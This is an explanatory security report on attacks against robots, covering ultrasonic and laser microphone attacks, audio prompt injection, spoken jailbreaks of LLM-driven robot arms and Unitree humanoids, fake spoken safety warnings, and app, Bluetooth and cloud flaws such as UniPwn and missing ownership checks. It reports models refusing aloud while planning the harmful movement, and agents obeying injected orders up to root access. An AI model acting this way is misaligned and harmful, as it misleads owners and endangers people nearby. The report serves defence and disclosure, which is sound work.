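A wake word is a word or phrase that makes a device start listening. It keeps the robot from responding to every conversation in the room, but it does little to prevent unauthorized use. Every unit of a product usually responds to the same word, which is printed in the manual and which any visitor can hear the owner say. An attacker could also play it through a television or a hidden loudspeaker. Once awake, the robot may keep listening for some time, as the Reachy Mini does throughout a session, so a bystander could add a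 command to a conversation the owner started.

### Sounds that people cannot hear

An attacker who shouts at a robot attracts attention. Inaudible attacks avoid this by exploiting an imperfection in ordinary microphones. Ideally, a microphone's output would be proportional to the sound that reaches it. In practice, as Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, explain, the output is closer to

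output = *k*₁*s* + *k*₂*s*² + *k*₃*s*³ + …

where *s* is the incoming sound and the *k* values depend on the microphone. The squared term mixes the frequencies in the sound. Two tones at 20,000 and 21,000 hertz are too high for most adults to hear, but squaring their sum also produces a tone at the difference, 1,000 hertz, which is in the range of speech. If an attacker shifts a recorded sentence up to such frequencies, the microphone itself brings a copy back down.

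DolphinAttack demonstrated inaudible commands on voice assistants in 2017. The early attacks needed special ultrasonic equipment and carried only short commands. Ling and colleagues used an ordinary loudspeaker and corrected the signal in advance for distortion, so that long sentences arrived intact. They tested 50 harmful requests, each worded as a jailbreak. In the standard set-up, an iPhone one metre away recorded the signal, a cloud service transcribed it, and a language model received the text. With Grok-4 as the target, the average compliance score was 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.76 at four metres. Thirty-two listeners tried to tell background noise with a hidden message from the same noise without one. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, which is what guessing would give.

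These tests used two phones and one commercial microphone, not robots. A walking robot's motors may drown out a faint signal, although the attack still worked on the phone with 60 decibels of street or restaurant noise. A robot may be easier to attack in another respect, because it is supposed to obey an order to walk to the front door, while Ling and colleagues had to get a jailbreak past a model's safety training.

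Other attacks through the microphone were also demonstrated on devices other than robots. The Light Commands experiments of 2019 showed that a laser beam of varying brightness can make a microphone register speech, even through a window, but the targets were phones, smart speakers and similar devices. In *SUAD* (2025), Liu, Zhu and colleagues sent inaudible commands to voice assistants through solid materials, so a barrier in the room no longer protected the device. In the case closest to a robot, researchers used inaudible commands to manipulate features inside an Audi, according to the survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025).

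Attackers can also target models that process sound directly, without a transcript, by changing a recording in ways that listeners do not notice but the model treats as instructions. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes recordings that the researchers prepared on their own copies of two models and then sent to commercial voice agents running versions of the same models. The agents misused their tools at rates of 0.58 and 0.65. The researchers had picked recordings that already worked on their own copies, so recordings not selected this way would probably succeed less often. They also sent the files straight to the services' programming interfaces instead of playing them through a loudspeaker to a microphone in a room. For robot makers, the result matters mainly if they use openly available models, because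 an attacker can practise on a copy.

Filtering out high frequencies often fails to stop an ultrasonic attack because the distortion happens earlier, in the microphone's diaphragm and first amplifier. Of the three devices that Ling and colleagues examined, two removed the high frequencies after that point, which erased the evidence of an attack but left the unwanted speech in place. Software that looks for leftover ultrasound could therefore work only on the third. Liu and colleagues propose playing an ultrasonic jamming signal that disrupts ultrasonic commands without affecting normal speech. An opaque cover over the microphone opening is a simple defense against attacks that use light, provided that it lets sound through.

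### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript normally leaves out who spoke, which direction the voice came from, and whether it came from a person or a loudspeaker. So the language model receives the owner's order and a stranger's remark as the same kind of text.

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested this on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2. A synthetic voice gave orders that contradicted the robot's task, Whisper transcribed them, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose where to drive. The robot went to the attacker's destination in all 30 runs for two of the orders and in 29 of 30 for another. Whisper transcribed that last order with a word error rate of 92%, yet the model still identified the destination, so poor transcription can't be relied on as a defence. Dorzhiev transcribed each recording once and reused the text, so the 30 runs measure how consistently the model obeyed, not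 how reliably a microphone in a noisy room would pick up the order. Dorzhiev and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) both report that text on a sign can reach the model through a camera in much the same way.

Dorzhiev also built a filter that checks text before the controlling model receives it. It stopped all the attacks it was designed for, but reworded versions got through in 58 of 570 trials. Almost any synonym list has such gaps. One of the filter's more effective rules blocks any message that names both of the robot's destinations, so it would also block an owner's order to visit one and then the other. Dorzhiev reports no false alarms, but each of the 20 harmless orders in the test named a single destination, so the test did not cover this case.

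An attacker may also want to stop the robot from working, which doesn't require saying anything harmful. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety warnings into the audio transcript of a simulated home robot. Some warnings were plain orders to stop, while others reported a danger such as an overheating motor. A robot should heed such warnings when they are real. They tested four models, from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and the Chinese laboratory OpenGVLab, and seven versions of the system prompt. The table gives averages over the four models for the five most effective warnings.

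| Instruction in the system prompt | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious, but do not stop fully | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| Require three signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

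"Any disruption" includes false alerts to people and replies that only acknowledge the warning when the robot should be continuing its task. Some of this happened without an attack, especially with Alibaba's model, so the column overstates the attacker's effect.

The instruction to obey only registered voices did little because the model received only a transcript and had to guess from the words whether the speaker was registered. Steinberg and Gal conclude that software must verify the speaker when it processes the sound, before a transcript reaches the model. Telling the model to distrust all audio reduced the stops much further, but by the paper's measure, every model then responded to under 7% of genuine warnings, so a robot would usually not react to a person shouting that a child is in the way.

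Two different warnings generally worked better than the same one repeated. With Alibaba's model, two different warnings stopped the robot in 90% of trials, compared with 46% for a repeated warning. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence, which makes sense when they come from separate sensors but not when one loudspeaker plays both. Warnings that the camera could contradict, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked. The warning about an overheating motor was more convincing because the model had no temperature reading to check it against. Giving the model that reading is a simple fix for this warning, though the researchers did not test it.

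### What the model does with the words

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) is the best-known test of spoken jailbreaks on real robots. It assumes an attacker who can only talk to the robot, as any user might. The researchers connected speech recognition and GPT-4-turbo to two robot arms, from Universal Robots and Elephant Robotics, and tried 35 harmful requests with each attack. On average, the arms carried out the harmful action in 68.57% of attempts. When the researchers made the same requests without a jailbreak, the arms carried out 8 of the 35 (22.85%).

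Even the lower figure is high for a robot that can pick up a knife. Both figures are out of date, however, because the tested models are from 2024 or earlier, like those in the Go2 jailbreaks. The computer tests in *BadRobot* already showed large differences between models. The strongest attack succeeded with 83% of requests on GPT-4-turbo and 45% on GPT-4o.

A less dated finding is that the models in *BadRobot* sometimes refused a request aloud while listing the movements for it in the part of the reply that the robot executes. Zhang and colleagues added a check that compares the spoken reply with the planned action. On one small model, it cut the success rate of attacks that exploit this mismatch from 36% to 21%. The success rate of attacks that described a harmful act in innocent terms fell only from 60% to 58%, because the spoken reply matched the planned action. A robot's software should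 therefore never treat a spoken refusal as proof that the model has planned no movement.

Whether a robot refuses a request can also depend on the language used. In their audit of the Go2, Huang and colleagues found that the robot rejected inappropriate requests in English but accepted equivalent ones in Chinese, answering with insults and unfiltered role-play. They suggest that the two languages pass through different filters or models, but they did not confirm the cause. They also argue that an attacker could use this weakness to make the robot move unsafely. This is plausible because the same model interprets spoken orders, but they demonstrated only offensive speech and did not report how many attempts they made.

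Steinberg and Gal found a related pattern in their simulation. Warnings in Chinese most easily stopped the two models from Chinese laboratories, while warnings in English most easily stopped the American ones. A maker that sells a robot abroad should therefore run its safety tests in every language the model understands, not only those in the product's menus, because an attacker can use any of them.

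### DARKNAVY's demonstrations

The most serious result on a real robot came from DARKNAVY, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai. At the 39C3 hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented *Skynet Starter Kit*, a study of Unitree's robots, including the G1 humanoid. According to the abstract, a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the software agent on the robot and led to root access.

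The G1's agent uses a ChatGPT model to turn speech into actions, and the researchers got it to run operating-system commands with root privileges, as heise's *39C3* reports. The jailbreak led to root access because the agent could run such commands. If the agent had been limited to a short list of movements, the same sentence could at worst have produced an unwanted movement. The maker could remove the path to root access by taking away the agent's ability to run system commands, checking the values in every function call, and running the agent under an account with few privileges.

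Qu and colleagues also compromised the robot in ways that did not involve speech. Press reports tend to conflate these with the voice attacks, so the table lists them separately.

| Weak part | What the attacker gained | Where the attacker had to be |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | Root access on one robot | Within earshot, or able to send the agent text |
| Radio remote control | The ability to steer the robot | Within radio range |
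| Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi | Control of a nearby robot | Within radio range or on the same network |
| Cloud management service | A way to reach any G1 connected to the internet | Anywhere online |

The radio remote control uses LoRa, a wireless standard, with no encryption and very weak authentication. heise reports that the team took over other people's robots without the pairing password, and that Unitree said it could fix this flaw only in its next generation of hardware. According to the speakers, combining the cloud flaw with the attack on the agent gave full control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and loudspeaker. A spoken command can affect only the robots that hear it, so the threat to a whole fleet came from the cloud service.

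The firm had shown an attack passing from one robot to another earlier in 2025 at GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) gives the most detailed account. The attackers took control of an internet-connected humanoid through voice interaction alone. That robot then used short-range radio to take over a second, offline robot in under three minutes. On the attackers' order, a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

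The voice flaw gave access to the connected robot, and a radio flaw let the attack spread to the offline one, whose short-range radio was still on. Accounts of the radio differ. Fanatical Futurist names NFC, which normally works over a few centimetres, while Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* says only that it was short-range wireless. The speakers' abstract for their Hamburg talk lists Bluetooth and LoRa but not NFC, so NFC may well be a reporter's error. Bluetooth is plausible, since a flaw disclosed in September 2025 can spread between Unitree robots over Bluetooth, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

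DARKNAVY published no success rate for the spoken attack. A demonstration shows that the attack can work, but a language model may respond differently to the same sentence on another day, and a contest audience does not see how many sentences failed during preparation. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, watched Qu seize a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, the firm's fastest reported takeover, but the article does not say that he used voice. Even a low success rate could still be a threat, because an attacker who needs root access only once can keep trying.

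### Checking who is speaking

Speaker recognition compares a voice with samples that authorised users have recorded. It most directly addresses the missing identity check, and Steinberg and Gal recommend it. They did not test a working system, but they tested giving the model the result as a label, with the operator's words marked as verified and the attacker's as coming from an unknown speaker. The labels cut the attack's success rate from 11.8% to 4.9% on one model and made almost no difference on another, while the rate was slightly higher on the remaining two. A label is only more text for the model to interpret, so the software in front of the model has to enforce the result, by dropping an unknown speaker's order or limiting the functions available for that request.

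Even strict enforcement fails if the attacker can sound like the owner. A recording of the owner may be enough if the robot accepts a fixed phrase, and voice-cloning software can make new sentences from a sample of someone's speech. Samples are easy to get from online videos, voicemail or a visit to the house. Recognition software can check for signs of a loudspeaker or synthetic speech, but cloning tools are improving too. Ling and colleagues' technique can carry any speech, so it could in principle deliver a cloned voice that nobody in the room hears, though they did not try this. Speaker recognition is still useful against televisions, visitors and pranks, but it should not be the only check before a robot unlocks a door or hands over medicine.

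Strict speaker verification will also sometimes reject the robot's owner, because a cold, old age or background noise can change how a voice sounds. In a hotel lobby or hospital corridor, the robot is meant to obey strangers, so enrolling anyone but the staff is impractical.

Push-to-talk suits such places better. The microphone works only while someone holds a button, so a hidden loudspeaker cannot wake the robot or give it orders while nobody is using it. A button on the robot's body shows that someone is standing next to it, which is often all the verification a reception robot needs. It doesn't show who that person is, and the microphone can still pick up a hidden sound while the button is held. A button in the companion app can also identify the user if the app and the robot check the login properly. Push-to-talk is a problem for people who chose a voice-controlled robot because they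 can't easily use their hands. Someone who has fallen and cannot reach the robot also needs it to respond to a shout.

If a bad order gets through, confirmation limits the damage, because the robot announces what it is about to do and waits for approval. A spoken "yes" is weak approval, because whoever gave the order can usually say that too, but the announcement at least alerts people nearby to an order they did not hear. Pressing a button or approving the action in the app is stronger, since the attacker then needs something other than sound. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write the announcement from the function call. *BadRobot* showed that a model's words and actions can disagree, so if the model wrote the announcement, the owner might approve something other than what the robot will do. However, requiring confirmation for each movement would not have stopped the G1's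 agent from running system commands directly.

People soon approve requests without reading them if a robot asks about every step, so confirmation should be rare. A hotel robot can give a guest directions without any check, but entering a guest room, opening a lock or lifting something near a person should require a physical action by someone with permission. The robot need not accept maintenance orders by voice at all. Steinberg and Gal's results give some support for a separate channel for such orders. When the operator's orders arrived as typed text, the warnings stopped the robot in 2% to 4% of trials, compared with 5% to 14% when orders and warnings both came as audio. However, the paper is inconsistent about which channel carried the warnings in the typed-text test.

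By contrast, a robot working among strangers has to obey a spoken order to stop from anyone, because a bystander in danger can't wait for it to recognise a voice or ask for confirmation. This means a prankster or a hidden loudspeaker can also halt it. The operator can limit the disruption by logging each spoken stop with its recording and having staff restart the robot after they have looked around. Stopping must also leave the robot in a safe position, which takes more than cutting the motors if it is carrying a load or standing on a staircase.

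## Weaknesses in the companion app and in Bluetooth setup

Approving an action in the companion app is safer than saying "yes" aloud only if the robot can distinguish the owner's app from an attacker's program, and some robots on sale cannot. The robot should check who is connecting both during provisioning and whenever an app opens a control channel. Some makers base that check on a secret, such as an encryption key, stored in the app itself.

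### Why an app is a poor place for a secret

Anyone can download an Android companion app and use free tools to turn it back into code that a programmer can read, including any key the developer left in it. Makers can scramble the code before releasing the app, but that only slows the work down. Every customer receives the same app, so a key found in one copy works for every robot that relies on it.

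*A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 507 Android apps that control robots, drones and wearable devices. The software looked for outdated encryption algorithms, unsafe settings, predictable random numbers, secrets stored in the code, and unprotected connections. It reported 12,975 instances of these problems. The researchers checked 244 by hand and confirmed 197, or about 81%. A fairly small group of apps produced a disproportionate share of the total, so it is a poor guide to the average app. The total also counts mistakes that don't give an attacker a way in, since an outdated algorithm sometimes protects nothing of value.

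In one case study, a service robot's app used strong authentication, requiring both ends of the connection to prove their identity with certificates. However, the developers had included the app's private key, which should have been secret, in the download. Anyone who extracted it could pose as a genuine app and send the robot movement commands. In another case study, a robot arm's app sent commands unencrypted, so a person on the same network could read them, repeat them or insert new ones.

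Li and colleagues link these mistakes to the way people use robots. Setup often takes place without an internet connection, which makes the certificates that protect websites awkward to use, and building a key into both the app and the robot is easier. Live video and steering need short delays, which tempts developers to drop encryption. Many apps also contain old code from suppliers of smart-home parts. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the code and don't know what the developers were thinking.

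A maker can support offline setup without using the same key in every robot. The factory can give each robot a random key and print it as a QR code on a label, placed on the body or in the box. The owner then scans the code with the app. An attacker can't find the key by taking the app apart, or see the label from the street. This adds a step in the factory, and the maker needs a procedure for owners who lose the label.

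### The audit of the Go2

Unitree used a shared key for its Go2 robot dog. In an audit published in December 2025, Huang and colleagues reverse-engineered the Android app, recorded its radio traffic and tested how the robot responded to forged and repeated messages.

The app encrypts its setup messages with AES, a sound cipher, but the key is fixed in the app's code and is the same for every Go2 and every copy of the app. Anyone with the key can decrypt a recording of the setup, including the Wi-Fi password, and forge messages that the robot accepts as coming from the app. Such messages could retrieve the robot's Wi-Fi settings, move the robot onto a network the attacker runs, or help the attacker claim the robot in Unitree's cloud. In the study of 507 apps, Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the audit's, decrypted a recorded setup session and read the network password from it. They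 also showed a Unitree robot dog obeying forged commands, which they say can make it stand up or suddenly collapse.

The standard remedy is to give each robot a random key, stored in protected hardware, and to use a new key for each session. A unique key is not enough if it can be predicted. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes vacuum robots whose keys anyone could work out from the serial number. Ecovacs had updates ready for all affected models by July 2025. Deriving keys from serial numbers would not protect the Go2 either, because it sends its serial number during setup.

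The Go2's handshake has a related flaw. The app begins each setup by sending one fixed word, encrypted with the shared key, and the robot checks that it decrypts to the right word. Since neither the word nor the key changes, the encrypted message is identical for every robot and every session. An attacker could therefore pass this check by replaying a recording, without knowing the key. The standard remedy is a challenge and response, in which the robot sends a random number and the app must return an answer that only someone with the key can compute, so an old recording fails. But an attacker who had extracted the shared key could answer any challenge, so Unitree would have to fix both flaws together.

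The app also failed to check properly that it was talking to Unitree's cloud. When a phone connects to a server over HTTPS, it should verify that a recognised authority issued the server's certificate and that the certificate belongs to the address the phone asked for. Unitree's developers replaced the address check with a function that approves every address. The code that Huang and colleagues print disables only this check, although they conclude that the app accepts any certificate. Disabling the address check is nearly as bad, because anyone can get a valid certificate for an address of their own. An attacker running a Wi-Fi hotspot could use one to pose as Unitree's cloud and read or change login tokens, serial numbers and the messages that set up the control channel.

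Developers can fix this by leaving the phone's standard certificate checks on and testing before each release that the app rejects false certificates. Other companies' apps have had similar faults to Unitree's. CISA's *Dreame Technology iOS and Android Mobile Applications* (August 2025) reports that apps for Dreame and MOVA robots accepted certificates that a server had issued to itself, and that Dreame did not respond to the agency. GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025) records a similar fault in plug-ins for the Ecovacs app. Fixing the app may not be enough, because Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the WebRTC software on Unitree's G1 humanoid robot did not verify certificates.

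Huang and colleagues could also log in to the Go2's computer over the network with a factory username and a trivial password, which the setup doesn't require the owner to change. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi network, including an outsider who had recovered its password from the setup traffic, could therefore open a command line on the robot without going through the app, the cloud account or the language model. The default login may not work on every unit. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes using a separate exploit to gain this kind of access to a Go2 with firmware (the software a maker installs on a device) version 1.1.7. The standard remedy is to ship robots with remote login switched off, and to give each unit its own random password if owners need remote login.

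The relay on the phone, which forwards any app's commands to the robot, accepts connections only from the phone itself. This doesn't keep out a malicious app installed on the phone, such as one posing as a game or a torch. The app could find the relay by trying the phone's ports, and the commands are easy to forge because their fields are predictable and they contain no proof of who wrote them. The attacker first has to get the app onto the owner's phone, so this flaw is harder to use against strangers than the shared key. Huang and colleagues recommend removing the relay or making every program that uses it authenticate itself.

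### UniPwn: Wi-Fi details that ran as commands

The shared key and the fixed handshake were already public, although Huang and colleagues describe all ten of their findings as previously undocumented. The security researcher Andreas Makris had posted the same key on X in July 2025. On 20 September, he and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that combines these two flaws with a more serious one.

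Once an attacker has passed the handshake, the robot accepts a Wi-Fi name and password over BLE. Its software inserts both into a system command that restarts the Wi-Fi connection, without filtering or escaping special characters, and runs the command with root privileges. An attacker can therefore include commands in the Wi-Fi details, and the robot will run them.

This is called command injection. As in prompt injection, data and instructions reach the machine as one piece of text, but command injection is much easier to fix. A developer can pass the name and password to the Wi-Fi program as separate values, so that the computer never reads them as commands. No one has an equally reliable way to stop a language model from treating data as instructions.

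*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), credits the discovery to Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov. It reports the same mistake in two of the robot's scripts, so Unitree has to fix both. The second script's flaw is listed as CVE-2025-60017, the shared key as CVE-2025-60250 and the handshake as CVE-2025-60251. Replacing the shared key would keep strangers out, but anyone authorized to change the Wi-Fi settings could still gain root access. The advisory adds that the short length of the two fields offers no protection.

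AHA! estimated the severity of CVE-2025-35027 at 7.3 out of 10, which is probably too low. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has some access rights, which the advisory calls "somewhat misleading" because the shared key bypasses the login. It also assumes that the attack can't interrupt the robot's work, but Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration reboots the robot. Correcting both assumptions raises the score to 8.8 under the standard CVSS formula.

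The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids because all four share firmware, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw's record in the US National Vulnerability Database. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add a third humanoid, the R1. Hackaday called UniPwn one of the first public exploits to work across an entire robotic product line.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues judged the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, with two layers of encryption around its configuration files. They broke one layer and part of the other, but an attacker using UniPwn did not need to break either.

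The researchers who found the flaw first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. The company said in July that a fix might take years and then, according to IEEE RAS, stopped responding. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers disclosed the flaw publicly, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon release them. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates did not fix the flaw. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that Unitree also described its robots as offline by default. Being offline does not protect them from UniPwn, which needs only BLE.

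Owners could do little in the meantime. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised them to disable Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Disabling Bluetooth blocks the attack, while an isolated network only limits what an intruder can reach afterwards. He added that owners would have to hack the robot to secure it properly, which is unrealistic for most of them. Makris said he had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2, but that they ignored him.

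### Spread from one robot to another

A robot taken over with UniPwn has everything it needs to attack others: a BLE radio, the shared key and a computer the attacker controls. Makris and Finisterre warned that it could scan for other Unitree robots in range and take them over without further human help. Software that spreads this way is called a worm. Keeping the robots off the internet does not stop it, because it spreads directly between robots over Bluetooth.

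An infected robot can carry a worm to new targets, unlike a fixed device such as a light bulb, which can infect only its neighbours. AHA! describes a scenario in which a robot is sent to a hostage situation or a bomb disposal, is infected when it comes within the attacker's radio range, and then infects other robots when it returns. Because the affected models share the same flaw, a robot dog could in principle infect a humanoid.

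There is some evidence that such spread works, but only on a small scale. UniPwn's published demonstration rebooted a single robot. At a contest, DARKNAVY passed an attack from one humanoid to another. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme tested a newer Bluetooth attack on two G1s in the same room. Nobody has measured how far a worm would get among dozens of robots in a warehouse. That would depend on how many were switched on, how close together they stood and which firmware they ran.

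Unitree could stop UniPwn from spreading by fixing any one of the steps the attack depends on. It could give each robot its own key, so that a key taken from one would not work on another. Or it could make robots accept new Wi-Fi details only for a minute or two after someone presses a button on the robot's body. Robots rarely need new Wi-Fi details, so pressing a button would be little trouble for owners, and it would also protect them against similar flaws that nobody has found yet. An update might never reach robots that are already infected, because, as Makris pointed out, an intruder could prevent them from installing new firmware.

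### CVE-2026-27510: altered programs from the phone

The Go2's app lets owners build small programs by arranging blocks on the screen, each of which stands for an action. The app stores the program, including a Python version, in a database on the phone. It then sends the program to the robot, which runs the Python code with root privileges. Until the fix in early 2026, the robot did not check whether anyone had altered the code or what the code would do.

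Laflamme and Ruikai Peng changed a program stored in the phone's database, and the robot ran the altered code when they pressed the controller keys assigned to that program. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* credits them jointly with the discovery. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail*, the key assignment survives a restart, so the owner could trigger the altered program weeks after an attacker changes it.

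VulnCheck scored the flaw 6.4, or medium. Android normally keeps one app's data away from other apps, so an attacker would need the phone in hand or another flaw to change the database. The app's marketplace is a more worrying route because the attacker wouldn't have to be near the robot or the phone. Owners share programs there, and NVD warns that a malicious one could run any code on every robot whose owner imports and starts it.

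Owners are entitled to program their own robots, but these programs had too much access. A program made of walking and turning blocks does not need root access. In the standard fix, the app sends only the list of blocks, and the robot checks that each action is permitted before running the program under an account with few privileges. A digital signature can also show that a program has not changed since someone approved it. But if the app signs programs with a key stored in its own code, an attacker can extract the key and sign any program.

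Laflamme and Peng discovered the flaw on 30 October 2025 while retesting an earlier attack, CVE-2026-27509, which used the robot's internal message system. Unitree had asked them to try it on newer firmware, 1.1.11, where it no longer worked. Unitree had blocked that route but had not fixed the underlying program runner, which the researchers reached through the phone's database the same day.

The researchers sent Unitree the details on 3 November. A few days later they learned that someone had passed their confidential report outside the company, and that a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory had posted it on X, apparently without realising it was private. They contacted the researcher, who removed the post. Unitree reproduced the attack on 18 November and opened an official reporting programme the next day. On 24 February 2026 it released firmware 1.1.13, which fixes the flaw, and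 introduced a strict review of programs uploaded to the marketplace. Laflamme's account of the fix relies on what Unitree told him.

Go2 firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 are vulnerable, and some earlier ones may be, so owners should check that their robots run 1.1.13 or later. The marketplace review should catch crude attacks, but reviewers can miss well-hidden code. The review also doesn't protect against someone altering a program on the phone after the owner has downloaded it.

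Unitree handled this report much better than UniPwn.

| | UniPwn | CVE-2026-27510 |
|---|---|---|
| Finders report the flaw | 14 May 2025 | 3 November 2025 |
| Unitree's reply | Says in July that a fix may take years | Reproduces the attack on 18 November |
| Public disclosure | 20 September 2025 | 26 February 2026 |
| Repair | Still missing from updates on 7 October 2025 | Firmware 1.1.13, 24 February 2026 |

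Laflamme praised the security team as prompt and respectful, though he thought it was badly understaffed. The comparison is not entirely fair to the people who worked on UniPwn, because that repair involved the setup process of several models and their apps, while CVE-2026-27510 concerned one feature of one robot.

### What the robots accept as proof of ownership

In most of these cases, the robot accepts commands from any program that can produce messages in the app's format, as if it were the owner. The shared key and the fixed handshake show only that the sender knows how the app works, which anyone can learn by reverse-engineering it. The relay forwards commands without even that proof, and the robot ran Python code only because it came from the app. Other makers have left out authentication entirely. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of consumer robots, reports that a HOBOT window cleaner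 accepted 16 commands over BLE without authentication, including movement and a factory reset.

A safer design would create a new key during setup, after the owner has pressed the button or scanned the label, and store it in the phone's protected hardware. The robot would then accept commands only from senders who prove they hold that key. But owners lose phones and want to share robots with their families, so makers usually issue keys through a cloud service, which must then check who is entitled to one. By 2026, setting up a G1 over Bluetooth required a key specific to that robot, but Paganini reports that Unitree's cloud would release it to any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot.

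## Account and ownership checks in the maker's cloud

Unitree's cloud had a record of who owned which robot, called the binding, that it could have used to refuse a stranger's request for a G1's key. A maker can let the wrong person create or delete such a record, or fail to check it when a request comes in. Researchers have found both mistakes in robots on sale.

### How a robot gets an owner, and loses one

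Huang and colleagues reconstructed the binding process in their audit of the Go2. It begins after the Bluetooth setup:

1. The app reads the robot's serial number, firmware version and basic settings, in messages encrypted with the key that all Go2s share.
2. The app sends Unitree's cloud a binding request containing the serial number, the model, the user's login token and a few other details.
3. The cloud looks up the serial number. If it finds no owner, it records this account as the owner and marks the robot as claimed.

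None of these steps proves that the person asking has the robot. The system accepts the first claim and checks later ones against it, an approach engineers call trust on first use. This can be reasonable if the first contact is hard to fake. On the Go2, the shared key makes it easy to fake, and the robot has no secret of its own to prove it took part, so a serial number and an ordinary account are enough to make the first claim.

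An attacker could therefore claim a new robot before the buyer finishes setting it up, or claim a used one after a factory reset, for instance when the owner sells it. Huang and colleagues add that someone briefly within Bluetooth range could collect the necessary details and bind the robot later from anywhere, although the cloud should refuse if the robot still has another owner on record.

To get past that refusal, an attacker would first have to remove the owner's binding. The request to unbind a Go2 also carries only a login token and no proof from the robot. According to the audit, an attacker could send this request by compromising the companion app, replaying a recorded request, or misusing the web pages built into the app. The robot then counts as unclaimed, and the attacker can bind it. If the owner takes it back, the attacker can repeat the process.

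Huang and colleagues reached these two findings by intercepting and replaying cloud requests. They do not report how many attempts they made or describe a complete takeover of another person's robot, so their evidence is stronger on the design flaw than on how reliably it can be exploited. Removing an owner is harder than claiming an unowned robot, because the attacker needs some access to the owner's app or a recording of its traffic. The app's faulty certificate check makes that traffic easier to record.

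A better binding process would require the robot to answer a challenge from the cloud with its own key, and someone to press a button on the robot's body, before anyone becomes the owner. For unbinding, the cloud can require a fresh login, accept each request only once and notify the owner.

Makers can also keep a robot bound to its owner's account after a factory reset, as phone makers do to discourage theft. The buyer of a second-hand robot then depends on the previous owner to release it, and the maker needs a procedure for cases where that owner has died or was a company that has closed.

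### One login, every robot

Suppose Anna and Ben own the same model of robot, and Anna's has the serial number 1001 while Ben's has 1002. When Ben opens the app, it sends his login token and asks for a picture from robot 1002. The cloud confirms that the token is genuine and returns the picture. Ben then changes the request on his phone to ask for robot 1001. His token is still genuine, so if the cloud checks only the token, it sends him a picture of Anna's living room.

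The faulty rule and the correct one differ by a single condition:

faulty: allow the request if the token is valid

correct: allow the request if the token is valid **and** owner(robot) = account(token)

The extra condition takes one look-up in the binding records. Without it, Ben can write a short program that tries one serial number after another, and get access to every robot the maker has sold from a single free account. Long, random serial numbers would slow him down, but they can't replace the check, because makers print them on boxes and robots send them over the air.

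The mistake is easy to miss in testing because the maker's own app only requests robots that belong to its user, so everything works for a tester with one account and one robot. To catch it, a tester needs two accounts and has to try every function on a robot using the account that doesn't own it. Developers can remove much of the risk by having the server build the list of permitted robots from the login, instead of accepting whatever serial number the app sends.

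DJI had this kind of fault in the servers for its robot vacuums. According to Fortune (2026), they treated Sammy Azdoufal, who later investigated the Eiliko, as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that DJI acknowledged a problem with how its servers validated permissions. The company also said that it had always encrypted the connections, but encryption only keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, and the servers were giving Azdoufal an owner's access.

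### UniBLEed

The most serious known consequence of a missing ownership check is root access to a humanoid robot. Olivier Laflamme published the attack, which he named UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026, after about three months of work on Unitree's G1. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The title of Laflamme's write-up, as given in Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), is broader and refers to "any" G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News found no confirmation that other Unitree robots are affected.

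The attack starts over BLE. The G1 accepted messages from a nearby device without pairing, the step in which two Bluetooth devices establish trust. A stranger could therefore request an encrypted package containing the robot's key. Only Unitree could decrypt the package, because the matching private key was in its cloud. This part of the design is sound and clearly improves on the shared key that UniPwn exploited a year earlier.

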